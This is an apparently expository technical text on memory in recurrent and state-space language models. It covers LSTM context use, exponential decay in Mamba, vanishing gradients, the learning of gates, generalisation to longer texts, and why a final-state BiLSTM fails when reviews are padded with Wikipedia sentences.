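Recent recurrent models also split into fast and slow parts. The network in *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) has fifteen memory heads, which are separate parts of the state that each decay at their own rate. Six of them lose half their content within 1 to 3 tokens, while the other nine take 5 to 322 tokens. Whether the slow heads contribute to predictions over long distances is still untested.

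### How much earlier text an LSTM uses

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of distance on predictions rather than on gates. They trained LSTM language models as usual on newspaper articles or Wikipedia, and altered the earlier text only at test time. In the simplest test, they gave the model only the most recent $n$ tokens. In others, they shuffled or reversed parts of the earlier text, removed certain kinds of words, or inserted random words from elsewhere.

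| Change to the earlier text | Distance beyond which it made little difference |
|---|---|
| Cutting it off | 150 tokens (newspaper), 250 (Wikipedia) |
| Shuffling or reversing one stretch of 20 tokens | 20 tokens |
| Shuffling or reversing everything before a given point | 50 tokens |

"Little difference" in the first row means a rise in perplexity of about 1%. The average of about 200 usable tokens falls between the lecturers' rules of thumb of 100 and several hundred. The number of usable tokens barely changed with model size or other training settings, but varied a lot with the word being predicted. Predicting determiners such as "the" required only the last 10 tokens and frequent words about 50, while infrequent words required more than 200.

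Beyond 50 tokens, word order had almost no effect on predictions, but replacing the words with random ones still made predictions worse. The state therefore still carried some information about which distant words had occurred, but that information was vague. When the correct next word had occurred only more than 50 tokens back, replacing that one occurrence with another word had no effect on predictions, whereas removing all the distant text made them worse. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that the state retains distant text as a rough topic.

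Removing the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) more than 5 tokens back raised perplexity by about 65%, while removing the same number of words at random raised it by 17%. Beyond about 20 tokens, only content words had a sizeable effect. The rough topic conveyed by content words is useful for sorting Yahoo! answers by subject, but much less useful for deciding whether "not" applied to "good" or to "bad" 100 words ago.

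The figure of 200 tokens measures how far back text still improves this kind of model's next-word predictions, not how far back the model could store information. For most words, the nearest sentence or two contains nearly everything useful. A network trained to reproduce a name from 500 words earlier might use its gates quite differently. The models were also never trained on shuffled or shortened text, so part of the measured harm probably comes from unfamiliarity.

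### Exponential decay in state-space models

State-space models have the same multiplication at their core. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, write the general update as

$$h_t = \Delta_t\, b_t(x_t) + A_t h_{t-1}$$

where $A_t$ plays the part of the forget gate and $\Delta_t$ sets how strongly the current token enters the state. A function $c_t$ then computes the output from the state, $y_t = c_t(h_t)$. They define the influence of token $s$ on the output at token $t$ as the size of the derivative $\partial y_t / \partial x_s$, which is how much the output changes with a small change in the token. Their theorem states that

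$$\left| \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_s} \right| \le C\, e^{-\kappa (t-s)}, \qquad \kappa = \ln \frac{1}{A_{\max}}$$

for some constant $C$, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest entry of $A_t$ at any step. It rests on three assumptions:

- The inputs stay within a closed and bounded range.
- $A_t$, $b_t$, $c_t$ and $\Delta_t$ vary continuously and have continuous derivatives.
- $A_t$ is diagonal, so each component of the state has its own gate, and every gate lies strictly between 0 and 1.

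The third assumption matters most. Mamba and many similar models satisfy it, but the simple additive memory $S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$ does not, because it multiplies the old state by exactly 1. The theorem also does not cover Gated DeltaNet, because its update is not diagonal.

As with the LSTM proof, a gate very close to 1 makes the bound loose. *Sessa* (Horbatko, 2026) shows this for Mamba, where each gate has the form $e^{-\lambda \Delta_t}$ with a positive constant $\lambda$. How much of an early token remains depends on the sum of the steps $\Delta_t$ over the tokens in between. If $\lambda = 1$ and the steps average 0.01, about 13% remains after 200 tokens, the same as for a forget gate of 0.99. If the model can keep the steps near zero over the whole stretch, it retains the token's information. Exponential loss is certain only if the average step stays above some positive value.

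Measurements suggest that real Mamba models do not keep their step sizes that small for long. In plots by Wang and colleagues, the logarithm of a token's influence falls nearly linearly with distance, as it would under exponential decay. This pattern appears in models of various sizes, both before and during training. An untrained model has not learned any language, so the pattern can't be explained entirely by the fact that natural language depends mostly on nearby words.

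They also ran a retrieval test on two large models, Mamba-Codestral-7B and the transformer Mistral-7B. They hid one false statement, such as "The capital of France is Madrid", in a long document and asked for the capital of France. A model that answers "Madrid" must have taken the answer from the document, since its training data would suggest Paris. The transformer's accuracy was about the same wherever the statement appeared. Mamba-Codestral's accuracy was higher when the statement was near the end of the document and dropped as it moved towards the beginning. The pattern fits the theorem, but the two models differ in more than architecture, since Mamba-Codestral, for example, is a model for writing code.

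Changing the gates themselves gives more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues trained small Mamba models on associative recall with one component's gate fixed at 1, so that the component never decays. In some versions they also fixed another component's gate at 0, so that this second component holds only the current token. The zero gate is meant to keep the states at different tokens from becoming too alike as layers are stacked. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

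| Mamba version | 64 pairs | 128 pairs | 256 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, unchanged | 98.4 | 81.8 | 36.0 |
| 2 layers, one gate fixed at 1 | 99.8 | 94.7 | 56.4 |
| 4 layers, unchanged | 99.2 | 82.1 | 33.5 |
| 4 layers, one gate fixed at 1 and one at 0 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 81.6 |

A single component without decay raised the two-layer model's score on 256 pairs by 20 points, so decay had been substantially lowering its score. The remaining errors may come from limited capacity, because 256 pairs are a lot to store. *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory* (2026) still treats decay as a basic limit on keeping precise details over very long inputs.

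### Channels that keep early tokens

In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave Falcon Mamba 7B, a language model without attention, lists such as "Mike likes Sara. Olivier likes Alice." and then asked it to complete "Mike likes". Accuracy was high for items at the beginning and end of the list and lowest in the middle. This pattern would not occur if every component decayed at a similar rate, because the first item would then always be the hardest to recall.

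To explain the good recall of early items, they multiplied all the gates after the first token, separately for each component of each channel. A channel is a group of state components that processes one dimension of the input. They counted a channel as long-term memory if more than 70% of its components kept at least 70% of their initial value until the end of the list. Such channels were rare and concentrated in a few layers, with an unusually large number in layer 17.

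They then set the gates of the slow channels to zero at the first item, in the three layers with the most slow channels. Recall of that item fell sharply. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen channels had little effect, so the model was using the slow channels to recall the start of the list. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) also finds that different layers of Mamba work at different timescales, and that some tend to retain information for a long time.

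These channels are consistent with the theorem, which allows slow decay wherever the gates are close to 1. The distances are also short. A list of eight items has about 32 tokens, and keeping 70% over that distance requires an average gate of about 0.989. The removal experiment also worked with lists of 32 items, or about 128 tokens, where keeping 70% requires about 0.997. Wang and colleagues tested much longer documents, which may be why they found that the beginning was the weakest position. In the smaller Mamba 1.4B, removing the slow channels had less effect with 32 items, probably because the model already had trouble recalling the first one.

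When Airlangga and colleagues inserted random tokens between the list and the question, recall accuracy fell at every position, especially for the last items. Recall of those items had been good because few gates had acted on them before the question, and the random tokens added more.

### Which tokens Mamba loses

Decay by itself depends only on a token's position and the gates after it. But Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, found large differences between kinds of text of the same length. They fed up to 256 tokens to trained Mamba models, which they left unchanged, and trained a second Mamba to reconstruct the text from the final state. They scored the overlap between the original and the reconstruction from 0 to 100. For the smallest model, with 130 million weights, the score fell from 98.6 at 4 tokens to 85.0 at 128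 and 66.6 at 256.

Numbers were left out most often. In news text of 256 tokens, the smallest model's reconstructions omitted 50.8% of them, and those from a model with 1.4 billion weights omitted 22.7%. Among names, those of organizations were omitted most often, at 35.8% for the smallest model and 12.3% for the larger one. With the smallest model at 256 tokens, reconstructions of mathematics problems scored 41.6, compared with 69.7 for ordinary web text. Reconstructions of tweets in African American Vernacular English scored 59.7, compared with 65.3 for matching tweets in Standard American English, although the two scores were practically equal at 4 tokens.

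Hossain and colleagues link these losses to how rare the tokens are in the training data. In a sample of that data, each distinct number token occurred 14 times on average, while each distinct determiner occurred about 16,000 times. Mamba also lost more tokens from texts that were harder for it to predict.

Some of the difference may come from the reconstruction. A decoder can often fill in a missing "the" from the surrounding words, but it can't guess a missing "42", so the method probably overstates how well the state keeps common words. Random number sequences, which can't be guessed from context, scored 0.5 at 256 tokens, though such sequences are also unlike anything in Mamba's training. It is unclear how the loss depends on position, because the study's text reports more omissions among early tokens while a figure caption reports more errors among late ones.

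## Why long memory is hard to learn by gradient descent

An LSTM can keep a word for hundreds of steps if its forget gates stay close enough to 1, but training has to find weights that produce such gates. Gradient descent does this by changing every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For the network to learn that word 10 of a 200-word review belongs in the final state, the gradient has to travel from the end of the review back to word 10, and it usually shrinks on the way. A network may therefore lose early words because it never learned to keep them, even if its design makes keeping them possible.

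### The product of derivatives

Take the simple recurrent network, $h_t = \sigma(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$, and suppose that the loss $L$ depends only on the last state $h_n$. The matrix $U$ acts at every word, so its gradient is a sum with one term per word:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial U} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_n}\, \frac{\partial h_n}{\partial h_k}\, \frac{\partial^{+} h_k}{\partial U}$$

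The last factor is the direct effect of $U$ on the state at word $k$, with the previous state held fixed. The middle factor carries the signal back from word $n$ to word $k$, and it is a product of one matrix per step:

$$\frac{\partial h_n}{\partial h_k} = J_n J_{n-1} \cdots J_{k+1}, \qquad J_i = \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_{i-1}} = \mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma'(a_i)\big)\, U$$

Here $a_i = W x_i + U h_{i-1} + b$, and $\sigma'$ is the slope of $\sigma$.

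Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2013), in *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks*, give a condition under which this product must shrink. Let $\lambda$ be the largest singular value of $U$, which is the most by which $U$ can stretch any vector, and let $\gamma$ be the steepest slope of $\sigma$. No $J_i$ can stretch a vector by more than $\eta = \gamma\lambda$. If $\lambda < 1/\gamma$, then $\eta < 1$ and

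$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_k} \right\rVert \le \eta^{\,n-k} \left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_n} \right\rVert$$

With $\eta = 0.9$, at most 0.5% of the signal remains after 50 words and less than a billionth after 200. The maximum slope is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the logistic function, so gradients vanish in a network with logistic units whenever $\lambda$ is below 4.

A larger $\lambda$ allows the gradient to grow, or "explode", but does not guarantee it, because the slopes are close to zero when the units are near their limits. The usual remedy for exploding gradients is clipping, which scales the gradient down whenever its length exceeds a threshold but does not strengthen a signal that is too small.

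The gradient as a whole does not vanish, because the terms for the last few words remain large. The loss therefore falls and the weights improve, so training appears to work, but almost all of the improvement is in how the encoder uses words near the end of the text.

Hochreiter analysed this decay in his 1991 diploma thesis in Munich. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent Is Difficult*, described a trade-off between learning efficiently by gradient descent and holding information for long periods. To hold a stored value steady while other words arrive, a simple network has to damp small disturbances to its state. This protects the memory from irrelevant words, but it also makes the memory hard to learn, because the training signal is a derivative, which measures the effect of a small disturbance and shrinks when that effect is damped.

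An experiment by Pascanu and colleagues shows that the simple network can learn to remember over longer spans than ordinary gradient descent teaches it to. The network read a long stream of symbols with an A or a B at two points, one near the beginning and one near the middle, and had to report the two letters in order at the end. Ordinary gradient descent failed on streams of more than 20 symbols, with or without clipping. The researchers then added to the loss a penalty that grows whenever the signal shrinks or swells from one step to the next. With the penalty, the network succeeded every time on streams of up to 200 symbols and also handled streams up to twice as long as those in training.

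So a network without gates could carry two letters across 200 steps, and the obstacle had been training it to do so. The penalty helped much less on ordinary English. It improved the score only from 1.42 to 1.41 bits per letter for predicting the next letter of newspaper text, and from 3.89 to 3.74 for predicting the fifth letter ahead.

Pascanu and colleagues also point out a drawback of keeping the signal from vanishing. A state that responds more strongly to early inputs responds to all of them, including the irrelevant ones, and the network can learn to ignore those only after it receives the errors they cause. The loss may therefore have to rise before it can fall, and gradient descent tends to avoid steps that raise the loss.

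### How open gates help

In an LSTM, the direct route from one cell state to the next is an addition, and its derivative is simply the forget gate:

$$\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial c_{t-1}} = f_t \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial c_n}{\partial c_k} = f_{k+1} \odot f_{k+2} \odot \dots \odot f_n$$

(This leaves out the indirect routes through the hidden state and the gates.) The same product determines how much of a stored value survives, so an LSTM with open gates retains early words and also receives a training signal from them. If the gates are half closed, the LSTM loses the early words and gets hardly any signal that would push the gates open.

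Learning long memory therefore depends heavily on the gates' initial values. Before training, the weights are small, so the forget gate is roughly the logistic function of its bias $b_f$.

| Starting bias | Forget gate | Signal left after 50 words | After 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.002 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

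A starting bias of 1 or 2 is common advice. It helps enormously compared with 0, but still leaves almost nothing after 100 words.

Pooling gives the gradient a shorter path. With mean pooling, each word's state receives $1/n$ of the gradient directly, and with max pooling, each component's gradient goes directly to the word with the largest value for that component. With final-state encoding, the gradient for a word in the middle of the text has to pass through half the text, whether the encoder reads forwards or backwards.

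### Gradients in the middle of a film review

Maini and colleagues measured how large these effects are in practice. They trained a single-layer BiLSTM with 256 hidden units and 100-dimensional pretrained word vectors for up to 20 passes through the data. They ran each experiment from five random starting points and set the initial forget-gate bias to 1 unless they were testing its effect. The final-state encoder and the four pooling encoders differed only in how they formed the text's vector.

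They computed the length of the gradient $\partial L / \partial h_t$ at every word of each film review, and rescaled the positions to run from 1 to 100 so that they could average reviews of different lengths. After training on the first 500 reviews, the gradient in the final-state BiLSTM was about $10^{-6}$ in the middle of the review. With a lower starting bias, the middle gradient was about $10^{-15}$ times the gradient at the ends. This ratio is close to the table's figure for a gate of 0.5 over 50 words, the distance to the middle of the shortest reviews in the collection. With every kind of pooling, the gradient was nearly the same at all positions.

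The gradient in the middle of the text recovers as the gates learn, but this may happen only after the model has fit its training data. Maini and colleagues measured the "vanishing ratio", the gradient at the middle word divided by the gradient at the first word. With only 1,000 training reviews, the ratio was still around $10^{-3}$ after 200 batches, when the BiLSTM already labelled nearly all its training reviews correctly. At 95% training accuracy, the ratio was 0.005 for the BiLSTM, compared with 0.69 for max-attention.

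They argue that the BiLSTM fits the training set using the first and last few words before its gates learn to pass the signal to the middle. Once it labels every training review correctly, the loss is close to zero and little gradient reaches any word. The gates may keep opening slightly, but accuracy on new reviews no longer improves.

A larger training set is harder to fit from the ends alone, so the explanation predicts that more data should help the BiLSTM more than the pooled versions. The test accuracies on unaltered film reviews agree with this:

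| Training reviews | Final state | Mean pooling | Max pooling | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 64.7 | 73.0 | 69.0 | 75.7 |
| 2,000 | 75.0 | 81.7 | 80.1 | 82.8 |
| 5,000 | 83.2 | 85.4 | 85.7 | 86.9 |
| 10,000 | 86.6 | 87.1 | 87.8 | 89.0 |
| 20,000 | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.9 | 90.3 |

The gap to attention shrinks from 11 points to less than 2. On Amazon reviews, the gap to max-attention shrinks from about 20 points with 1,000 training reviews to less than 1 with 25,000. The architecture stays the same, so a fixed limit on memory can't explain the poor results with little data.

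The gradient measurements alone would not establish this, because half-closed gates weaken both the stored information and the training signal. A BiLSTM whose gates lose the middle of the review would do badly on it even if gradients reached every word. The accuracies with large training sets also don't prove that the BiLSTM has learned to use the middle, because the first and last sentences of a film review are often enough to tell whether the reviewer liked the film. The insertion experiments by Maini and colleagues test the use of the middle more directly.

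### Gates have to be learned through the same weak signal

The usual explanation of the LSTM is that its gates solve the vanishing gradient problem. In *The RNN Homunculus*, Fan, Manolache and van Gemert (2026) argue that this explanation is correct but incomplete, because it assumes that the gates take useful values. In philosophy, a homunculus is a little man inside the head who is meant to explain how a person sees or thinks. The explanation fails because his own mind then needs explaining. The gates similarly need explaining, because the network computes them from the current word and the previous state, much as a simple recurrent network would.

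The gradient that trains a forget gate can be very small. Let $\delta_t$ be the gradient that arrives at the cell state $c_t$. Because the gate $f_t$ multiplies the old cell state $c_{t-1}$, the gate's gradient is $c_{t-1} \odot \delta_t$. $\delta_t$ has already come back through all the later words, so if their gates are half closed, the gate at an early word receives almost no information about whether it should have stayed open. Backpropagating through the gate's logistic function then multiplies the gradient by $f_t(1 - f_t)$, which is 0.25 for a gate of 0.5 and about 0.01 for a gate of 0.99.

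However, the network uses the same gate weights at every word, and their gradient is a sum over all positions. If some training texts have the relevant words close to the end, those texts contribute a strong gradient to the shared weights. Once the network has learned from them which words to store, the same gates can work across longer stretches. Fan and colleagues designed a task to test this idea.

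Each sequence contains two informative tokens, either both from the group {0, 1} or both from {2, 3}. The rest are random filler tokens from 4 to 11. The network must report which group the informative tokens come from and whether they are equal, which makes four classes. Random guessing gives 25% accuracy. A network that remembers only one informative token can identify the group but has to guess whether the two are equal, so it gets 50%.

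In the hard examples, the informative tokens are the first and last of the sequence. The easy examples are just as long, but both informative tokens are among the last ten. The training set had 1,000 examples per class, all test examples were hard, and each result is an average of 25 runs. The LSTM and the GRU each had 10 hidden units.

When all the training examples were hard, every network learned the task on short sequences. As the sequences grew longer, the simple recurrent network failed first, then the GRU and the LSTM dropped to about 50%. When 20% of the training examples were easy, the GRU and the LSTM stayed at about 90% or higher at all tested lengths. The simple network remained near 50% on long sequences, even with 24 hidden units, so the easy examples helped only the networks with gates.

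In another version, only the group {2, 3} had easy examples. Accuracy on that group stayed above about 90%, while accuracy on {0, 1} rose to between 70% and 85% on the longer sequences. Swapping the groups gave a similar result. The networks apparently learned something general about ignoring filler, which both groups share, but still had to learn separately how to store each group's tokens.

Fan and colleagues also examined single training runs of a GRU, using a version with one group and sequences of 100 tokens. With only hard examples, training accuracy rose slowly to about 70% while accuracy on new sequences stayed near 50%, a sign that the network was memorizing. The largest gradient to reach the early tokens was about $10^{-12}$. With 40% easy examples, the network improved on the training data for a while without getting better at new hard sequences. Then, around the 55th to 60th pass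 through the data, accuracy on both jumped to 100%. Gradients at the early tokens reached $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$, and the gates now retained the state at filler tokens and updated it at informative ones. These are individual runs, and the stronger gradients could be partly a result of the learning rather than its cause.

With 100-token sequences, easy examples worked best when the two tokens lay within a moderately sized window at the end. A very small window contains too little filler for the network to learn to ignore it, and a very large one makes the examples hard again.

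The failure with hard examples may depend on unfavourable starting biases. The LSTM and the GRU began with gate biases between about −0.3 and 0.3, so their gates started near 0.5, as in the first row of the table of starting biases. Chien and colleagues' ordinary LSTM, whose gates started at high values, apparently learned to carry symbols over a delay of several hundred steps. Starting with the gates open may therefore supply the same signal as easy examples do.

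Evidence from newer designs is mixed on how much the architecture matters. In the simplified networks minGRU and minLSTM, the gates depend only on the current token, but the signal to an early gate still passes through the product of all later gates. Both networks fell towards chance on long sequences when trained only on hard examples, but scored 100% in every run when 40% of the examples were easy. Mamba and xLSTM, a modernized LSTM, averaged above 80% from hard examples alone, although some runs failed. Fan and colleagues do not know why these two learn more reliably. Mamba's initial step sizes, between 0.001 and 0.1, may help because they make the state decay slowly from the start of training.

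All these networks have fewer than 2,000 weights, and it is unclear how to find or add suitable easy examples in real text. In film reviews, evidence near the end should help the gates learn, but Maini and colleagues found that it let the BiLSTM fit a small training set too early. In the token task, 80% of the examples cannot be solved from the last ten tokens, so the loss stays high until the network learns the long dependency. Short dependencies probably help only if enough examples still require long ones.

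### Exponential slowdown in linear networks

The experiments show training that stalls, but not how the delay grows with distance. Li, E and colleagues (2020), in *On the Curse of Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved a result about this for recurrent networks without a squashing function. They treat time as continuous. Let $\rho(t)$ be the weight that the correct output gives to the input from $t$ time units ago. A simplified network with $m$ units can produce weights of the form

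$$\hat\rho(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i e^{-w_i t}$$

and if the input is random noise, its loss is

$$J = \int_0^\infty \big(\hat\rho(t) - \rho(t)\big)^2 dt$$

The gradient for one of the decay rates is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_k} = -2 a_k \int_0^\infty t\, e^{-w_k t} \big(\hat\rho(t) - \rho(t)\big)\, dt$$

Suppose the network has learned the recent part of $\rho$ correctly and is wrong only about inputs from long ago. The loss is still large, but the factor $e^{-w_k t}$ makes the gradient tiny at the times where the error lies, so training reaches a plateau where the loss hardly changes.

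The theorem covers targets with a recent part, which the network already matches at the start, and a distant part centred at a delay $D$. (The paper writes $\omega$ for $1/D$.) For large $D$, the training time needed to change the loss noticeably is at least proportional to

$$\frac{e^{cD}}{D^2}$$

for some positive constant $c$. If $c$ were 0.1, an invented value, going from a delay of 50 to one of 100 would multiply this minimum by about 37, and going from 100 to 200 would multiply it by about 5,500.

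The assumption that the network starts with the recent part already learned is restrictive, but the BiLSTM trained on film reviews behaved similarly, fitting the ends of the reviews first. The proof doesn't cover gated networks. In numerical tests, Li and colleagues found similar plateaus in networks with tanh units and with Adam, a widely used refinement of gradient descent, so the effect is not limited to the simplified setting.

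Long memory may also require a larger network. For a target whose weights fall off as a power of the distance, the number of units proven sufficient for a given accuracy grows exponentially as the decay becomes slower. This is an upper bound, so fewer units might be enough. The slowdown in training is more firmly established, because the proof gives a lower bound on the time required.

### Texts longer than the training texts

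A recurrent model can read a text of any length, but its training texts have a maximum length. In *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) found that the published Mamba-2 models, which had trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, became much worse at predicting the next word on longer texts. The older tokens must have been interfering with the models' use of recent ones, because a model that forgot everything older than 2,048 tokens would never have more text to work from than it had in training, and so would not have this problem.

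To measure the interference, they compared the model's predictions after the full text with its predictions after only the part from token $t$ onwards:

$$\mathrm{EffRem}_T(t) = d\big(q(\cdot \mid x_{0:T}),\; q(\cdot \mid x_{t:T})\big)$$

Here $q$ is the list of next-token probabilities and $d$ is a distance that ranges from 0 to 1. In normal text, tokens from thousands of places back should rarely matter, so the value should be near 0 for small $t$. It was high for the Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion weights, meaning that dropping the opening tokens of a text four times the training length changed the model's predictions substantially.

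Buitrago Ruiz and Gu propose the "unexplored states hypothesis", that recurrent models fail on longer texts because the state takes on values that did not occur in training. During training, the state always starts at zero and evolves for 2,048 tokens, so the model learns to work with only the states that occur in that span. In the smallest Mamba-2, the spread of the state's values was nearly twice as large at token 8,192 as at token 2,048. Training on longer texts reduced the problem, and more training on short texts made it worse. One model with 85 million weights failed on longer texts only after training on at least 7.5 times the usual amount of text for its size.

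To test the hypothesis, they trained the models with nonzero starting states for 100 extra steps, about 0.02% of the original training. They then tested the models on texts of up to 32,000 tokens.

| Starting state in the extra training | 370 million weights | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Slightly better | Still fails | Still fails |
| Noise with the mean and variance of real final states | Much better | Much better | Still fails |
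| Final state from a different text | Works | Works | Works |
| Final state from the preceding part of the same text | Works | Works | Works |

Results improved as the starting states became more realistic. In the last two methods, the gradient stops at the boundary between texts or parts, so the models learned to cope with long texts without a training signal that crossed the boundary. Training for 500 steps extended the range to 128,000 tokens. The architecture stayed the same, so this failure came from the training.

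Training with states from a different text may work partly because those states hold content unrelated to the text that follows, so the model practises making predictions despite an irrelevant history. The study did not directly test whether the method makes the model more robust to unrelated text.

Good predictions on long texts do not require long memory, so Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also tested retrieval. They trained the 780-million-weight model to find a five-digit number hidden in texts of 2,048 tokens, using matched noise as the model's starting state. After this training, it found the number every time in texts of 256,000 tokens. Copying arbitrary strings remained difficult. A small Mamba-2 trained on strings of 50 to 100 tokens copied 27% of the characters correctly in strings of 300 tokens. That rose to 47% when its starting states in training were the final states from other sequences.

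### Learning rates in associative recall

When architectures are compared, a low score may reflect poor training rather than poor memory. In *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) did more than 3,000 training runs on associative recall and copying. Their recall task had a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens and several questions per sequence. Two-layer transformers solved it over a wide range of learning rates, while Mamba scored near zero at most learning rates and near 100% within a narrow window.

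With a finer search over learning rates, Mamba solved the task on sequences much longer than its width. Earlier researchers had concluded that a recurrent model's width must roughly equal the length of the sequence, but they had tried only a few widely spaced learning rates, which could miss the range that works. Boesch and Wee's gain from a larger learning rate also suggests that results depend on the choice of learning rate.

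Tuning did not remove every difference between designs. Hyena, another alternative to the transformer, still fell well short at small widths. The shape of the network also mattered in the copying task:

| Model | Layers | Width | Weights (millions) | Copied correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 | 16% |
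| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 | 100% |

Adding layers helped Mamba little, but adding width, which enlarges the state in each layer, was enough for perfect copying. This fits the capacity argument, so training is not the only constraint. Some architectural differences also favour Mamba. On one recall task, a single-layer Mamba scored 99% and a single-layer transformer scored 2%. Adding a short convolution raised the transformer's score to 99%.

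Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect that vanishing gradients cause the narrow window of learning rates. In Mamba and Mamba-2, the decay of the state also weakens the training signal. DeltaNet, the forerunner of Gated DeltaNet, corrects the value stored under the current key and leaves the parts of the state at right angles to that key unchanged, so the signal does not have to shrink. Of the recurrent models they tested, only DeltaNet was as insensitive to the learning rate as a transformer. Their explanation is a hypothesis, and DeltaNet's larger state may also have contributed to its stability.

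## Random sentences around a text and the bias towards its two ends

A final-state BiLSTM trained on a small set of film reviews gets hardly any training signal from the middle of each review, so it should rely mostly on the first and last words. Maini and colleagues tested this by adding random Wikipedia sentences to reviews. Adding them at both ends ruined the network's predictions, while adding the same amount of text at one end did much less damage. The failure persisted even when they trained the network on padded reviews.

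### Where the added words go

Adding 480 words from Wikipedia to a review of 240 words, the average length in the IMDb collection, makes two thirds of the text unrelated to the task. Final-state encoding uses only the last state of each LSTM, so the damage should depend on how many unrelated words each LSTM reads after the review.

| Position of the review | Forward LSTM: unrelated words after the review | Backward LSTM: unrelated words after the review |
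|---|---|---|
| Start of the text | 480 | 0 |
| Middle | 240 | 240 |
| End of the text | 0 | 480 |

With the review in the middle, both LSTMs read 240 words of Wikipedia last. A constant forget gate of 0.99 would preserve 9% of a value stored at the nearest edge of the review and 2.7% of one stored at its centre, 360 words away. The training signal starts out fading much faster, because a starting bias of 1 gives a forget gate of about 0.73, and 240 words at that value shrink the signal to about $10^{-33}$ of its strength. Real gradients fade less steeply than this rough estimate, but they could fade far less and still be too weak to be useful.

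When all 480 unrelated words are on one side of the review, one LSTM still reads the review last. It only has to clear the unrelated text from its state, which it can do by lowering its forget gates when the review begins. The other LSTM has to retain the review while reading those 480 words, but the classifier can work without its output.

### Padding only the test texts

In their first experiment, Maini and colleagues trained five encoders on 10,000 unpadded reviews, then added varying amounts of Wikipedia sentences to the test reviews only. The encoders were a final-state BiLSTM, the same BiLSTM with mean pooling, max pooling or attention, and their own variant, max-attention. They did this for both IMDb and Amazon reviews. The Wikipedia sentences are too varied to point consistently to one of Amazon's twenty product categories.

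As predicted, padding at both ends lowered the final-state BiLSTM's accuracy more than padding at one end did. Mean pooling also lost a lot of accuracy, while max pooling, attention and max-attention lost much less.

Simple arithmetic accounts for the trouble with mean pooling. When two thirds of the words come from Wikipedia, the average becomes

$$s = \tfrac{1}{3}\, s_{\text{review}} + \tfrac{2}{3}\, s_{\text{Wikipedia}}$$

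and the classifier has only ever seen averages of reviews. Max pooling is not safe by design either, because each component now has 720 candidates for its maximum instead of 240. Its good results suggest that the components that matter for sentiment seldom take high values in plain statements of fact.

A BiLSTM can look robust to padding on one side because the padding disturbs the LSTM it hardly uses. On IMDb, text added after the review had little effect on the final-state BiLSTM, which suggests that the network relied mostly on its backward LSTM. In an earlier version of the paper, a network trained on 5,000 Yelp reviews was instead little affected by text added before the review. In slides about the work, Maini and colleagues explain that a BiLSTM trained on little data relies on only one of its two LSTMs, and that this preference weakens as the training set grows.

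None of these networks had seen a Wikipedia sentence during training, so unfamiliarity could explain some of the losses. The second experiment rules out that explanation.

### Training on padded texts

Maini and colleagues next built training sets in which 66% of every text came from Wikipedia, with a separate set for each position of the review. The test texts almost certainly had the same padding, because in the appendix they measure how these same models respond to individual words of the test texts, and their plots mark the boundary between the original text and the Wikipedia sentences. Their remark that the test set "remains the same for fair comparisons" probably means that it did not change with the number of training examples, not that the test reviews had no padding.

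With 10,000 training reviews from IMDb, the test accuracies in percent were:

| Encoder | No padding | Review at the start | Review in the middle | Review at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 86.6 | 84.5 | 50.3 | 85.9 |
| Mean pooling | 87.1 | 83.6 | 84.1 | 84.8 |
| Max pooling | 87.8 | 86.9 | 86.0 | 87.2 |
| Attention | 89.0 | 86.9 | 86.7 | 87.1 |
| Max-attention | 88.5 | 87.1 | 86.8 | 87.2 |

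On Yelp, the final-state BiLSTM scored 51.4%, about chance, when the review was in the middle of the padding. With the review at either end, it scored at least 92%, a loss of at most about 2 points. On Amazon, its accuracy fell from 76.2% to 5.1% with the review in the middle, about the same as guessing among the twenty categories, but only to 70.8% with all the padding on one side.

The pooled encoders computed their states with the same kind of BiLSTM, and none of them lost more than 4 points on IMDb. The collapse therefore requires recurrence combined with an output method that uses only the two final states. Mean pooling did badly without training on padded texts but recovered almost completely with it. This is plausible because a classifier can learn to subtract the typical contribution of Wikipedia text and amplify the rest.

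The final-state BiLSTM still failed when it had more training data. With the review in the middle, it scored 50.1% on IMDb after training on 20,000 reviews and 7.8% on Amazon after training on 25,000. On ordinary reviews, a training set of that size brought it within 2 points of the pooled encoders.

### Why training on padding did not help

The collapse could mean that the network cannot carry information from the review through 240 words, or that it never learned to. Maini and colleagues favour the second explanation. They think the network fits its training set before any useful gradient reaches the middle of the text.

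The ends of the padded texts contain no information about sentiment, but the random sentences there are distinctive. If each training review keeps the same Wikipedia sentences throughout training, the network can learn to recognise the review by its padding and memorise its label. This does not help it classify new reviews. Drawing fresh padding on every pass through the data would block this shortcut, but it would not by itself strengthen the gradient, so the network might instead get stuck at a high loss.

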